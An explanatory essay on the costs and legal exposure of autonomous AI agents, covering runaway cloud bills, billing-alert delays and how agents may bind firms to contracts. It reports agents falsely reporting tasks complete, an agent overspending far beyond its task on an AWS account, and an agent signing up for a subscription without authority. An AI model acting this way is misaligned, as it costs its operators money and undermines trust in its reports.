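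AWS, Amazon's cloud business, treats leftover resources of this kind as a common problem. Jamison (2026), in *AWS Bill Shock Preventer*, offers start-ups a ready-made agent that searches an account for idle and "zombie" resources and for missing budget alerts. A user can't safely rely on the agent that left the resources behind to mention them. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers, some of them trying to cause trouble, interacted with live agents for two weeks. They recorded uncontrolled use of computing resources and several cases in which an agent reported completing a task when the system's state contradicted the report.

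The best-documented runaway deployment happened in May 2026 on DN42, a hobby network where members practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) describes how it began, and InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* summarises what followed.

1. The operator asked an agent to join the network and create an index of it. The operator gave the agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline of the following week, when its access key would expire.
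2. On May 9 the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, explaining that its instructions prevented it from writing code in their repository. They told it to read the guide and closed the request.
3. To scan the network, the agent decided that it needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It wanted to scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity in case a machine failed.
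4. The agent described this set-up in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds everything listed in a file. It then applied the template repeatedly, which created duplicates of the whole set-up.
5. About a day later the operator noticed a card charge of $6,531.30 and shut the agent down. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

The design was excessive even for the agent's own target. Each server could handle 22.5 gigabits per second, so one would have been enough, and the five together had more than five times the necessary capacity. DN42 members estimated that a rented server costing $5 a month could have handled the whole job.

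Repeating the deployment then multiplied the mistake, because applying a CloudFormation template under a new name builds another copy of the set-up. To update the existing one in place, the agent has to reuse the same name on every attempt, as it would with an idempotency key.

Lan Tian's account includes a passage on wasting the agent's AWS traffic, under the heading "Gaslighting the AI Agent", so members of the network may have pushed up the $6,531.30 bill on purpose. That makes the total a poor guide to what an agent would cost if left alone. Such interference wouldn't excuse the oversized servers, and an agent on the open internet will sometimes meet people who run up its bill for fun.

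The operator had given the agent unlimited access to a metered account, apparently without setting a budget. According to the chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have chosen a smaller server, but replacing the model would not limit access to the account or set a budget.

### Loops in company systems

A financial company lost far more in far less time, about $50,000 in under an hour. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) gives the details. The company used an agent to correct discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it used to handle the record failed. It kept trying to fix the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls. The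 incident, which did not involve an attack, also disrupted live transactions.

That is more than four calls a second at about $3.30 each, over twenty times the cost of the example check above. No person could have approved those calls one at a time, and someone looking at the account hourly might have seen nothing until the calls were over.

*Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code* is a June 2026 complaint from a user of Google's AI Studio about a program that the site's app-building agent had written. The program called Google's Gemini model inside a loop whose exit condition was never met. The user ran it as supplied and received a bill they described as very high. Google Cloud's support staff said they could not handle the dispute and sent the user to a public forum. The post doesn't state the amount and gives only the user's side. Still, it is plausible that an agent could finish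 a program that appears correct but runs up charges when the user later runs it.

Amazon itself had a much larger overrun, which the Financial Times reported in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, a project that used Claude to match author records with product listings ran 860% over budget. If the $1.8 million was the whole cost, the budget was a little under $190,000. Nobody noticed the overrun for five months, and the project failed. An auditing tool overspent by about $541,000 and a delivery system by $134,000. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* says such mistakes were once "trivially cheap".

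Published accounts don't support citing the Amazon project as an example of a runaway agent, as people sometimes do. The Next Web attributes the overspending to the choice of an expensive model and a lack of spending controls. It mentions loops that resend the same prompt as one general cause of such bills, but doesn't say that this happened at Amazon. Amazon replied that it was experimenting and learning, and that a few isolated examples did not represent how its teams work. The case does show that a company that sells cost controls to others can fail to notice a seven-figure overrun for months.

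### Bills run up with stolen keys

Some of the most alarming AI bills come from stolen access keys rather than from anything an agent did. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for one day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to language models. The keys gave access to every model, although the agency's chatbot needed only a cheap one.

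Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports similar thefts that cost victims more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in all. The thieves resell the access. Strangers committed these frauds, so they are not evidence of how carefully agents spend money, and counting them as agent failures would greatly exaggerate the problem. As in the DN42 case, though, the account holders found out from the bill.

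### Why spending alerts arrive late

Most cloud services let a customer set an alert, such as an email when the month's spending passes $100. On AWS, that email can arrive a day after spending passes the limit, though customers often assume it will arrive immediately.

AWS records actions and costs separately. When someone starts a server, a log called CloudTrail records the request within minutes. The cost appears later, because AWS has to collect the usage, price it and add the charge to the customer's account. According to InfoQ, billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and AWS's budget alerts use that data.

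If spending runs at a steady rate r, the alert is set at A and the delay is L, the customer has spent

A + rL

by the time the alert arrives. For the agent that checks every minute, r is $216 a day. It passes $100 after about 11 hours, and the email arrives 24 hours after that, when the total is about $316.

Lowering the threshold has a limited effect because it doesn't shorten the delay. An alert set at $10 would arrive after the firm had spent $226, a full day's spending past the threshold. The DN42 agent ran up about $6,500 in roughly a day, and at that speed a $100 alert could have come only after the card charge. The financial company's agent would have finished its loop many hours before any such email.

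People had this problem before AI agents. In *Good news! AWS === FML refund!*, a developer who had set an alert at $20 describes getting the alert email when the bill had already reached $1,102. AWS refunded 83% of the bill after a long exchange.

AWS also offers spending alerts that don't depend on fixed thresholds. Its Cost Anomaly Detection service learns an account's usual spending pattern and flags departures from it. AWS (2026) announced on August 19 that the service would now cover models from other companies on Bedrock, including Claude, with no set-up required. Before then, a customer with anomaly detection switched on could have received no warning from it about a sudden rise in spending on Claude. The service still relies on billing data, so it cannot flag a charge before the charge appears there.

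Billing data can also be wrong. In July 2026 a fault at AWS caused some customers' estimated bills to jump from cents to billions of dollars. TechSpot reports that Bill Radjewski, who runs a college football website and had never paid more than two cents a month, received an alert for $1.5 billion. Amazon said the estimates did "not reflect actual usage and charges" (Shanklin, 2026, *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*). If a customer had set up software to shut everything down when estimated costs passed a limit, the error could have taken down a working website.

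Alerts on actions avoid most of the delay. The DN42 operator could have asked for a message whenever anyone started a large server or built a new set of resources, and would have received the first one within minutes. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the stolen-key case, recommends doing this and keeping budget alerts as a safety net. But someone has to be awake to read the message, and the customer has to decide in advance which actions should trigger one. An alert for large servers would never have gone off for an agent that rereads its context every minute, because catching that requires counting calls to the model.

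### Alerts and hard stops

Customers easily confuse spending alerts with hard stops because both involve setting a number, but only a hard stop prevents further spending.

*The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of a billing-software company, gave an agent a prepaid wallet for buying tokens. A prepaid balance normally limits what an agent can spend, but Jenkins had set this wallet to charge another $1,000 to a card whenever it ran out, so the $1,000 limited each charge but not the total. The agent used up $1,000 over a weekend, the wallet refilled, and the agent kept spending. Jenkins was relaxed about it and thought the efficiency was worth an occasional surprise.

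AWS Budgets can automatically take an action, such as applying a policy that blocks further use, as well as send an email. InfoQ points out that these actions depend on the same delayed figures as the alerts, so a burst of model use could run for hours before the block takes effect. In the stolen-key case, that would have been long enough to spend the entire $14,000. The customer doesn't have to be awake for the block to apply, but spending can still exceed the chosen amount.

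Flat-rate subscriptions come closer to stopping runaway charges. The $200 ChatGPT plan includes a weekly Codex allowance, which Relux Works used up fifteen times over the summer of 2026, typically within 23 hours of the start of the week. The company lost days of use but owed nothing extra for the wasted tokens. A customer paying by the token would have kept the agent running and been billed for the same loops.

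Customers can also restrict what an agent can start. On AWS, a company can put the agent in a separate account and apply a service control policy, a rule that refuses certain requests whatever permissions the agent has. InfoQ suggests using one to block large servers and any models the agent doesn't need. The policy refuses a request when the agent makes it, so it doesn't depend on billing data. A block on large servers would have stopped the DN42 agent from starting its first 48-processor machine. But it limits only the price of each server, not how many there are or how long they run, so an agent that kept redeploying small servers could still build up a large bill.

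## Accepting terms by clicking, or by using a service

A limit on spending or server size doesn't stop an agent from accepting a contract, because accepting terms usually costs nothing at the time. In the data-service example, the agent ticked a box to accept the supplier's terms, then returned every minute to check for the October report. Ticking the box is the obvious way to form a contract, but the repeated visits could also form one. American courts have held companies to a website's terms because their robots kept using the site.

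Whether the agent's actions count as the firm's own depends on the law of authority and on statutes such as section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. If they do, the remaining question is whether those actions amounted to accepting the terms.

### Agreement by conduct

A court decides whether someone agreed to a contract from what the person said and did, not from what they privately intended. Lawyers call this the objective test. A customer who sits in a barber's chair and has a haircut owes the price without ever saying "I agree", because the customer has assented by conduct. A customer who signs a contract without reading it is usually bound by it too.

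But the person must have had reason to know that the action would count as agreement. Judge Sonia Sotomayor (2002) applied this limit to free software in *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corporation*. Netscape offered a web browser and SmartDownload, an add-on for downloading files. The browser's installer displayed a licence and stopped unless the user clicked "Yes". SmartDownload's page had only a "Download" button, and the sole mention of its licence was below the button, where users had to scroll down to see it.

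When users sued Netscape for allegedly tracking their downloads, the company tried to send them to arbitration under the licence for its SmartDownload add-on. The court refused, because a reasonably careful user would not have known that the licence existed. The users had clicked "Yes" to accept the browser's licence, but that licence did not cover a dispute about the add-on.

A coding agent can encounter either situation when it installs software. Some installers stop until the user accepts a licence, and others let the user accept it in advance with an option in the install command. Adding that option is much like clicking "Yes", since the agent must do it deliberately and the installation fails without it. If the agent merely downloads a free program whose licence is out of view, *Specht* suggests that it has accepted nothing, at least by the standard for human users.

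### Clicked terms and linked terms

In *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), the law firm Proskauer describes designs ranging from clickwrap to browsewrap. In clickwrap, the user ticks a box or presses a button marked "I agree", and courts often enforce the terms. In browsewrap, a page merely links to the terms, and the seller treats any use of the site as acceptance. Sign-in wrap falls between the two, with a line of text near a button such as "Purchase" stating that the user accepts the linked terms by pressing it.

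Linked terms can bind a user who actually knew about them. They can also bind a user who had inquiry notice, meaning the page showed enough to make a reasonable person look further. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, set out California's version of this test in *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025). The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something that unambiguously shows agreement.

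In *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), the same court found that customers had not accepted a home-alarm company's terms by placing an order. The notice was in small grey text, well away from a "Place order" button with lettering about twice the size. The company had used larger, darker type for a nearby warning that it would save the customer's card details. Two of its forms for a trial of the monitoring service also failed to secure acceptance, partly because the company told customers that they agreed by "submitting this number" but labelled the button "Next".

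One of the two customers later saw another form, which both sides agreed had created a contract. That acceptance was enough to send all of the customer's claims to an arbitrator, who would settle any dispute about which ones the clause covered. An agent that completes a long sign-up goes through every screen, so it can bind its user even if only one screen is designed well enough to form a contract.

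Small differences in page design can decide these cases. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (Judge Kidd, 2026), a divided appeals court held that a subscriber to a video service, Roger Tejon, had not accepted its terms. The subscription page had two large red buttons and, below them, a small grey link to the terms. Judge Branch dissented, arguing that a reasonable person would have noticed a link directly under the buttons. Proskauer contrasts this with *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage* (2026), in which another appeals court enforced terms linked in small text just below a button. There the link was blue and the text said that clicking the button meant agreeing to the terms, but the judges still called the question close.

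An agent can't reliably predict how a court would judge a particular page. If it needs to avoid accepting a contract, it should treat clicking any sign-up button near a link to terms as a possible acceptance.

### Verio's daily robot

*Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004) concerned software that never clicked on anything. Register.com registered internet domain names and had to let the public look up the owners' contact details. Verio, which sold website design, built a robot that looked up new registrations every day so that Verio could market its services to the owners.

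Register.com attached a notice to each answer saying that, by submitting the query, the user agreed not to use the data for mass marketing by email. It later extended the notice to cover marketing by post and telephone. Verio stopped using the data for email but kept using it for letters and calls, and Register.com sued.

Verio argued that it had never accepted the terms, because the notice arrived only after its robot had received the data from each query. Judge Pierre Leval compared this to a roadside fruit stand. A visitor takes an apple, bites into it, and sees a sign on the way out that apples cost 50 cents. The visitor may owe nothing for that apple. But the visitor then comes back for more several times a day, arguing each time that the sign was not visible until after the first bite. The visitor already knows the price by then, and so owes 50 cents for each new apple.

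Verio also argued that it had known about the terms but rejected them. Leval replied that someone who takes a benefit while knowing its conditions accepts those conditions, even if there is no "I agree" button. Verio could either accept Register.com's terms or not take the data.

The decision depends heavily on Verio's admission that it knew the terms, which Register.com had also written to it about. Leval acknowledged that the argument about late notice would have had considerable force if Verio had sent only a few sporadic queries. Because Verio sent queries daily and admitted knowing the terms, the court didn't have to decide whether frequent visits are enough to bind a company when nobody there knows the terms, as in the data-service example.

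Two facts also make the ruling less firm. It upheld a preliminary injunction, an order made before trial, so the court only had to find that Register.com was likely to win its contract claim. The third judge, Fred Parker, began drafting an opinion for Register.com, changed his mind and drafted one for Verio, then died before the decision. The other two judges attached his draft to their opinion.

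### A robot that could not read

A California trial court went further in *Cairo, Inc. v. Crossmedia Services, Inc.* (2005). Cairo ran a search engine for sales at local shops, and Crossmedia alleged that Cairo's robots visited its pages thousands of times a month to copy promotions. Nearly every page carried a notice saying that anyone who continued past that page or used the site agreed to the linked terms. Those terms banned robots and required any lawsuit to take place in Chicago.

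Cairo's robots could not read the terms and did not report them to anyone. The court nevertheless wrote that Cairo's "repeated and automated use" of the pages could justify imputing knowledge of the terms to the company, which means treating it as if it had known them.

The court relied on actual as well as imputed knowledge. Cairo admitted that it had known about the terms since about October 31, 2004, and according to CrossMedia the robots kept visiting afterwards. The court held Cairo to the Chicago clause even though Cairo denied knowing about that clause, so it may be enough for a company to know that terms exist. However, the ruling decided only where the lawsuit could take place, and the court marked it as not for citation.

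*Cairo v. Crossmedia Services*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, calls the court's "unquestioning adoption" of *Verio* troubling. It objects that *Verio* confuses contract with quasi-contract, a rule under which someone who takes a benefit may have to pay for it even without an agreement. The objection has some force, because the authorities Leval cites mostly concern a duty to pay, as when a buyer kept some hats. A duty to pay for a benefit, such as 50 cents for an apple, doesn't obviously imply agreement to other terms, such as a requirement to sue only in Chicago.

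The case for holding a company to a site's terms is stronger when the people running its robot know about them. According to Internet Library, a website that summarises internet cases, a federal court in California took that view in 2003 when it let Ticketmaster pursue a contract claim against a competitor whose search robot collected concert information from Ticketmaster's site.

### A rule written for software

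The courts in these cases adapted rules made for people, while the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000), known as UCITA, has rules for programs. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted the model law it is based on, so few agents' contracts will fall under it, but it sets out in detail how software accepts terms.

UCITA covers contracts for electronic information, which would include the firm's $30 report but not a pair of shoes. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts on a person's behalf without anyone reviewing the action at the time. Such a program accepts terms in two steps.

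1. The program gets an opportunity to review the terms. The seller must present them in a form that "a reasonably configured electronic agent" could respond to.
2. The program then signs the terms electronically, or does something that indicates acceptance in the circumstances.

Under UCITA, a person accepts by conduct only if the conduct is intentional and the person has reason to know that the other side may take it as agreement. UCITA requires neither of a program. The first step is the customer's main protection. If a seller put its terms in a format that ordinary purchasing software couldn't process, the software would not accept them by buying something. When two programs make a contract with each other, a court can also grant relief for fraud or electronic mistake, under the section *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*.

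UCITA doesn't define "reasonably configured", and the phrase probably covers more now than it did in 2000, when few purchasing programs could respond to a paragraph of English. A seller might then have needed to supply a price or restriction as structured data, but a language model can respond to almost any text. UCITA also lets a website provide the opportunity to review by displaying its terms, or a link to them, prominently near the product's description. A seller could therefore argue that an ordinary web page is enough even when the customer is using an agent.

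### Four versions of the polling agent

If the supplier's terms are only a link in the page's footer, the agent has probably not accepted them by checking for the October report. *Specht* and *Tejon* would protect a person who visited that page, and a bare link gives less notice than CrossMedia's pages, which stated that using the site counted as agreement. The supplier could cite *Cairo* and point to the agent's 1,440 visits a day. Its argument would be much stronger if someone at the firm learned about the terms, perhaps from a letter of complaint, and left the agent running.

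Suppose the supplier sends its terms with every response, as Register.com did. The first check probably doesn't accept them, because they arrive only with the response. By the end of the day the agent has received them 1,440 times, so its visits are hardly sporadic, but unlike Verio, the firm has not admitted knowing the terms. If a court treats what the model has read as the firm's knowledge, the firm is in almost the same position as Verio. A script that searches only for the word "October" does not process the terms. A firm that used one might therefore be better off, but *Cairo* suggests that this is not a complete defence.

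Ticking the box was the agent's clearest acceptance. The agent had to tick it to continue, and under the objective test it doesn't matter whether the agent opened the terms first. Under UCITA, a term is conspicuous if a program can't proceed without acting on it. The firm could still argue that the agent had no authority to accept, or that a particular clause is too unfair to enforce.

Terms can also change while the agent keeps using a service. In *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile*, the Ninth Circuit (2026) considered new terms that Tile, which makes tracking tags, had announced by email in October 2023. Tile needed them because the arbitration clauses in its earlier terms had proved ineffective, according to *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email* on Goldman's blog. The email said that customers who kept using the company's apps after a date in late November would be accepting the new terms.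 TechSpot reports that one customer later found the email in her spam folder. Another said she never saw it, and had downloaded the app in 2024 solely to search for a suspected stalker's tracker. The court held that both customers had agreed to the new terms.

The same court reached the opposite result in *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc* (2026). Thermo Fisher had emailed an employee, Scott Rickes, about an arbitration agreement, and treated staff as having agreed unless they opted out within 45 days. As the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains, the company's records did not show that Rickes had opened any of its four emails, and the court refused to treat silence alone as acceptance.

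Both rulings are memoranda, which the Ninth Circuit does not generally treat as precedent. But if other courts follow them, a polling agent's user is in a weaker position than Rickes, because the agent uses the service every minute. Under a notice like Tile's, the agent could accept new terms within a minute after they take effect. The firm can reduce this risk by giving the supplier an email address that somebody reads, and by setting the agent to stop when the terms change.

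### What notice means for an agent

In *Tejon*, Kidd quoted an earlier ruling that notice must suit "the reasonably prudent Internet user, not … the expert user". Rules about size, colour and white space make sense for a person glancing at a screen, but many agents receive the page as text, in which a faint grey link and a large red button are both a few words. An agent that works from screenshots receives something closer to what a person sees. One that collects data through a supplier's programming interface may never receive the web page or its footer.

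A court could keep the human standard and ask whether the page would have alerted a reasonable person to the terms. That would protect customers from sellers who hide terms where only software will find them, such as in white text on a white background. But it might let a firm escape terms that its agent had read in full and summarised in its log.

Another approach is to look at what the agent received. In *Specht*, the evidence did not show that users had seen the licence notice. An agent's log may record what text reached the model and when, so a seller could sometimes prove more about what an agent received than about what a person saw. Receiving a clause still might not amount to knowing about it, because the clause can be in 50,000 tokens of context without affecting what the model does, and the agent may not have mentioned it to anyone.

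If the page contains only a link, a court would also have to decide whether a sensible agent would have opened it. Cost is a poor excuse for not opening it, because a model priced at $3 per million tokens can read 20,000 words of terms for about eight cents. A firm would be prudent to assume that a log showing its agent read the terms will count against the firm.

### A record for every clause

An agent that can read every clause could also record its response to each one, and *Anumati* (Ravi Kiran Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a system that requires this. Kadaboina had earlier built software that stored each version of a company's terms and each customer's acceptance. A company could use it to prove what customers had accepted and when, but the median customer had spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen.

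Anumati, named after the Sanskrit word for consent, uses three types of record:

- A PolicyDocument contains one version of the seller's terms, divided into clauses that software can process. A hash of the contents reveals any later change.
- A ConsentRecord contains the agent's response. It must have an entry for every clause, stating whether the agent understood the clause and whether it disputes it.
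- An AdherenceEvent covers a single later action. Before acting, the agent cites the relevant clause and gives its reasons for going ahead, refusing or referring the decision to someone else.

An agent can accept some clauses and dispute others. The seller's software then blocks only the services that the disputed clauses govern. A tick box usually offers no such choice. When the seller publishes a new version, the agent must review the terms again before using the service, so it could not accept new terms just by continuing to poll. A change to the agent's model, tools or instructions can also trigger a new review, because a different model might interpret the same clause differently.

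Kadaboina demonstrated the system with two agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. A marketing agent accepted three restrictions on how it could use some data. It then requested an analysis for behavioural profiling, which the system blocked, and one for statistical purposes, which the system allowed. The demonstration showed that the records can work with existing agent protocols, but did not test how well agents understand contracts. Kadaboina notes that the model might produce a different consent record if run again on the same terms.

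The main weakness is that the agent attests to its own understanding. It can mark a clause as understood and then break it, out of dishonesty or because it misread the clause, and the seller cannot check the entry. Kadaboina argues that even a false entry would make liability clearer than having no record. That may help the seller more than the customer, because the seller keeps the authoritative copy. In a dispute, the seller could produce an entry in which the firm's agent declared that it understood the 12-month minimum. Such an entry would come close to the admission of knowledge that defeated Verio's argument.

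## When the agent's acceptance binds its principal

The data service can use a log to show that the agent ticked the box and received every clause, but it must also show that the agent's acceptance counts as the firm's. The firm will argue that nobody there agreed to a subscription. The software can't owe the $49 a month itself, so a court can either treat the agent as a tool the firm was using or borrow rules from the law on human agents.

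Whether a court treats the AI agent as a tool or like an employee can decide the case. A company can't escape an order by arguing that its fax machine had no authority to send it, but it can sometimes escape an order that an employee signed without authority.

On its face, American agency law does not allow software to be an agent. In an agency law textbook, Kleinberger (2011) writes that a computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) also requires an agent to be a person. The excerpts come from a summary of case law that judges often follow.

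A company is also unlikely to succeed by blaming the program. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case concerned misleading information from a seller's software, so the tribunal did not decide when a customer's software can accept a contract.

### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

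Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). UETA's definition of an electronic agent, like UCITA's, covers a program that acts without a person's review, which describes an AI agent well.

In their official comments, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool and reason that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, because "the tool has no independent volition of its own". They assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, but foresaw that software might one day learn and act autonomously. They wrote that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognise those abilities, but did not explain whether this should make the user more or less responsible.

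Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to the person whose act produced it. According to the comments, this includes acts by a person's electronic agent, such as a computer its owner has programmed to order goods when stock information falls within set parameters. This makes it hard for the firm to argue that only the software placed the order. But the owner in that example chose in advance what the computer would order, whereas the firm never chose a subscription. Under Section 9, the order's legal effect also depends on the circumstances and other law.

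Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, which answers the objection that nobody at the firm saw the terms. The data service's checkout program is also an electronic agent, since the comments treat an online bookseller's system as one. According to the comments, the intention a contract normally requires comes from programming and using the machine.

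Under the section, a contract *may* be formed in this way, so the lack of human review is no obstacle, but not every automated exchange creates a contract. The section also leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so whether the 12-month minimum is part of the deal depends on the rules about notice and assent. A seller arguing for a broader reading could quote the drafters' introduction, which states that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine", but the same introduction stresses that UETA is "NOT a general contracting statute".

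Section 10 covers errors, so it looks like the natural place for the firm to find help. It protects an individual who makes a slip while dealing with someone else's program, for instance by typing 1,000 instead of 100 in an online shop. If the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, the individual can escape the order by meeting three conditions:

- The individual promptly tells the seller about the error and that they did not intend to be bound.
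- They take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the seller asks.
- They have not used it or benefited from it.

The firm can't use this rule because its own program made the error. The comments call this a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake, unless the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it. State versions keep the same limit. For example, the Arizona State Legislature's *Effect of change or error* covers an individual's error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person".

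Section 10 might not give much more protection to an employee who ticked the box by hand, because a confirmation screen would count as an opportunity to correct the error. The comments also treat access to information alone as a benefit, so someone who has opened a report bought by mistake can no longer use the rule. The section gives sellers a reason to add confirmation screens for people, but not to check whether a customer's software has made a mistake.

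### Was the sign-up part of the job?

If a court borrows from agency law instead, it will begin with what the firm told the agent. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to take the action. This authority is express if the principal's words cover the action, as in "subscribe to the data service", and implied if the action naturally goes with the task, as when somebody sent to collect a parcel signs for it.

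*Relationships between Principal and Agent*, a textbook chapter, gives an example of where implied authority ends. Sam appoints a broker, Alberta, to find a buyer for some land at no less than $150,000. Alberta finds a buyer at $160,000 and signs the contract. The signature doesn't bind Sam, even though the price is above Sam's minimum, because Alberta's job was only to find a buyer.

Whether the subscription was incidental to getting September's report depends partly on what the data service sold. If anyone could buy the report for $30 without subscribing, the agent had no need to start a trial, and the firm has a good argument that it never authorised one. If the service sold reports only to subscribers, signing up was the only way to complete the task. Even then, a sensible employee would probably have asked before committing the firm to 12 months at $49, a total of $588 and nearly twenty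 times the price of the report.

The data service could point out that the firm also wanted to hear about October's report, so it apparently had a continuing interest in the service. The firm would reply that it asked for a message when the report came out, not a year's subscription.

Past dealings could decide a close case. In *Ratification*, DeMott considers it relevant whether the principal knew of similar earlier actions and acquiesced in them. Her view carries weight because she was the Restatement's Reporter, the scholar responsible for drafting it. A firm that has paid for three earlier trials without complaint will find it harder to object to a fourth.

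The test depends on what the agent reasonably believes, so it is awkward to apply to software. A court could avoid deciding whether a model has beliefs by asking what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instruction.

### Does a saved card make the agent look authorised?

Suppose the firm had told its agent never to start a subscription. The agent would have no actual authority to start the trial, but the data service could still rely on apparent authority. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), both kinds of authority require a reasonable belief traceable to the principal's actions, but the agent must hold that belief for actual authority and the third party must hold it for apparent authority.

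The data service would argue that the firm made the agent look authorised by giving it a working card. But the firm gave the card to its own software and told the service nothing. The service saw the card number only because the agent entered it. An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, and entering a card number seems closer to such a claim than to a statement by the firm.

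A login can be better evidence. If the firm itself had opened an account with the data service, agreed to be responsible for orders placed through it, and then given the agent the password, the service's belief would be traceable to the firm. The link would be clearer if the firm had also told the service in writing that its software would be placing orders.

Many sellers won't know they are dealing with an agent. If the data service assumes that someone at the firm filled in the form, it has no belief about an agent's authority, but it might argue estoppel, a rule that stops people from denying an impression they have created. Under the Restatement, a person can be liable for carelessly causing someone to believe that a transaction was on the person's account, if the other side justifiably relied on that belief and was harmed as a result. Giving software an unrestricted card might be careless.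 But the service loses almost nothing by opening a trial account, so it would struggle to show harm. A printer that had already printed 5,000 brochures that the agent ordered would have a stronger case.

Switching an agent off doesn't necessarily end its power to bind its principal, because apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Apparent authority ends only when the seller can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. A firm that has let its agent order from a supplier for months should therefore tell the supplier when it withdraws permission.

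### Keeping the report after learning of the charge

Even if the agent had no authority, the firm can adopt the deal afterwards. Lawyers call this ratification, and it binds the firm as if the agent had had authority from the start.

DeMott writes that a principal must know all the material facts to ratify an agent's act, and that ambiguity counts against ratification. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Ratification* requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the agent's acts. Silence alone is usually not enough, but it can be if earlier dealings would lead the seller to take it as approval. Keeping a benefit can also show consent.

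DeMott illustrates the limits of ratification with *Siener v. Zeff* (2008). A lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court refused to find clear ratification without further investigation of the facts, because the paperwork contained no statement that accepting compensation would approve the settlement.

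Whether the firm ratifies the subscription depends largely on when it learns about it and what it does next. The firm does not ratify it by reading September's report before anyone knows about the trial. Someone who sees a $49 charge on the bank statement knows that the firm has a subscription, but may not know about the 12-month minimum. If someone then reads the terms and keeps using the subscriber pages, the data service has a good case that the firm has accepted the deal. The firm should stop the agent's checks as soon as it decides to object, because continued use could look like approval.

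Keeping the report is more ambiguous. The firm paid $30 for the report separately, so it can argue that it kept what it had bought and rejected everything else. That argument is weaker if only subscribers could buy the report, or if $30 was a discounted price for subscribers. DeMott warns that letting a principal adopt the attractive parts of a transaction and drop the rest would be unfair to the other side.

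The firm might also argue that if software can't be an agent, nobody can ratify what it does, but this would help the firm very little. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a case about unauthorised advertising by text message, in which the court held that companies could not ratify the act of someone who was not their agent. A court that accepted the firm's argument would probably treat the software as a tool, so the sign-up would be the firm's own act and would need no ratification.

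### Quoine and the law of mistake

Both approaches leave room for the firm to argue that the contract was a mistake. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered how that argument works when no person knew about a contract until after it was made. Quoine ran a digital currency exchange, and B2C2 traded there using its own software.

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed its own orders. The program could no longer see prices on other exchanges, and the exchange's list of open orders gradually thinned out.
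2. B2C2's software worked out its prices from that list. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that the software could keep running if the list was empty.
3. On April 19, Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
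4. The best price available was B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin, the ether was worth around 12.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms stated that filled orders were irreversible. Quoine replied that the trades were invalid because its two customers had bought by mistake.

A contract usually still binds both sides when one of them made a mistake, since nobody could rely on an agreement if the other side could escape it by claiming to have misunderstood. Singapore law makes two exceptions. A contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably in relation to it.

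The first exception requires a mistake about a term of the contract. To explain what that means, the court relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871 in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The trainer had to pay even if the farmer knew about that belief, unless the farmer also knew that the trainer thought the farmer was promising old oats.

According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a four-judge majority held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. They found no mistake about the price, because each side's software had done what its designers intended. The customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was similar to the trainer's belief about the oats.

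The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case the mistake did count. Quoine asked the court to consider whether the two sides would have agreed to the trades if they had met on a trading floor just beforehand and known the facts. The majority called this "wholly artificial", because both sides had chosen to trade through software without a last look at the price.

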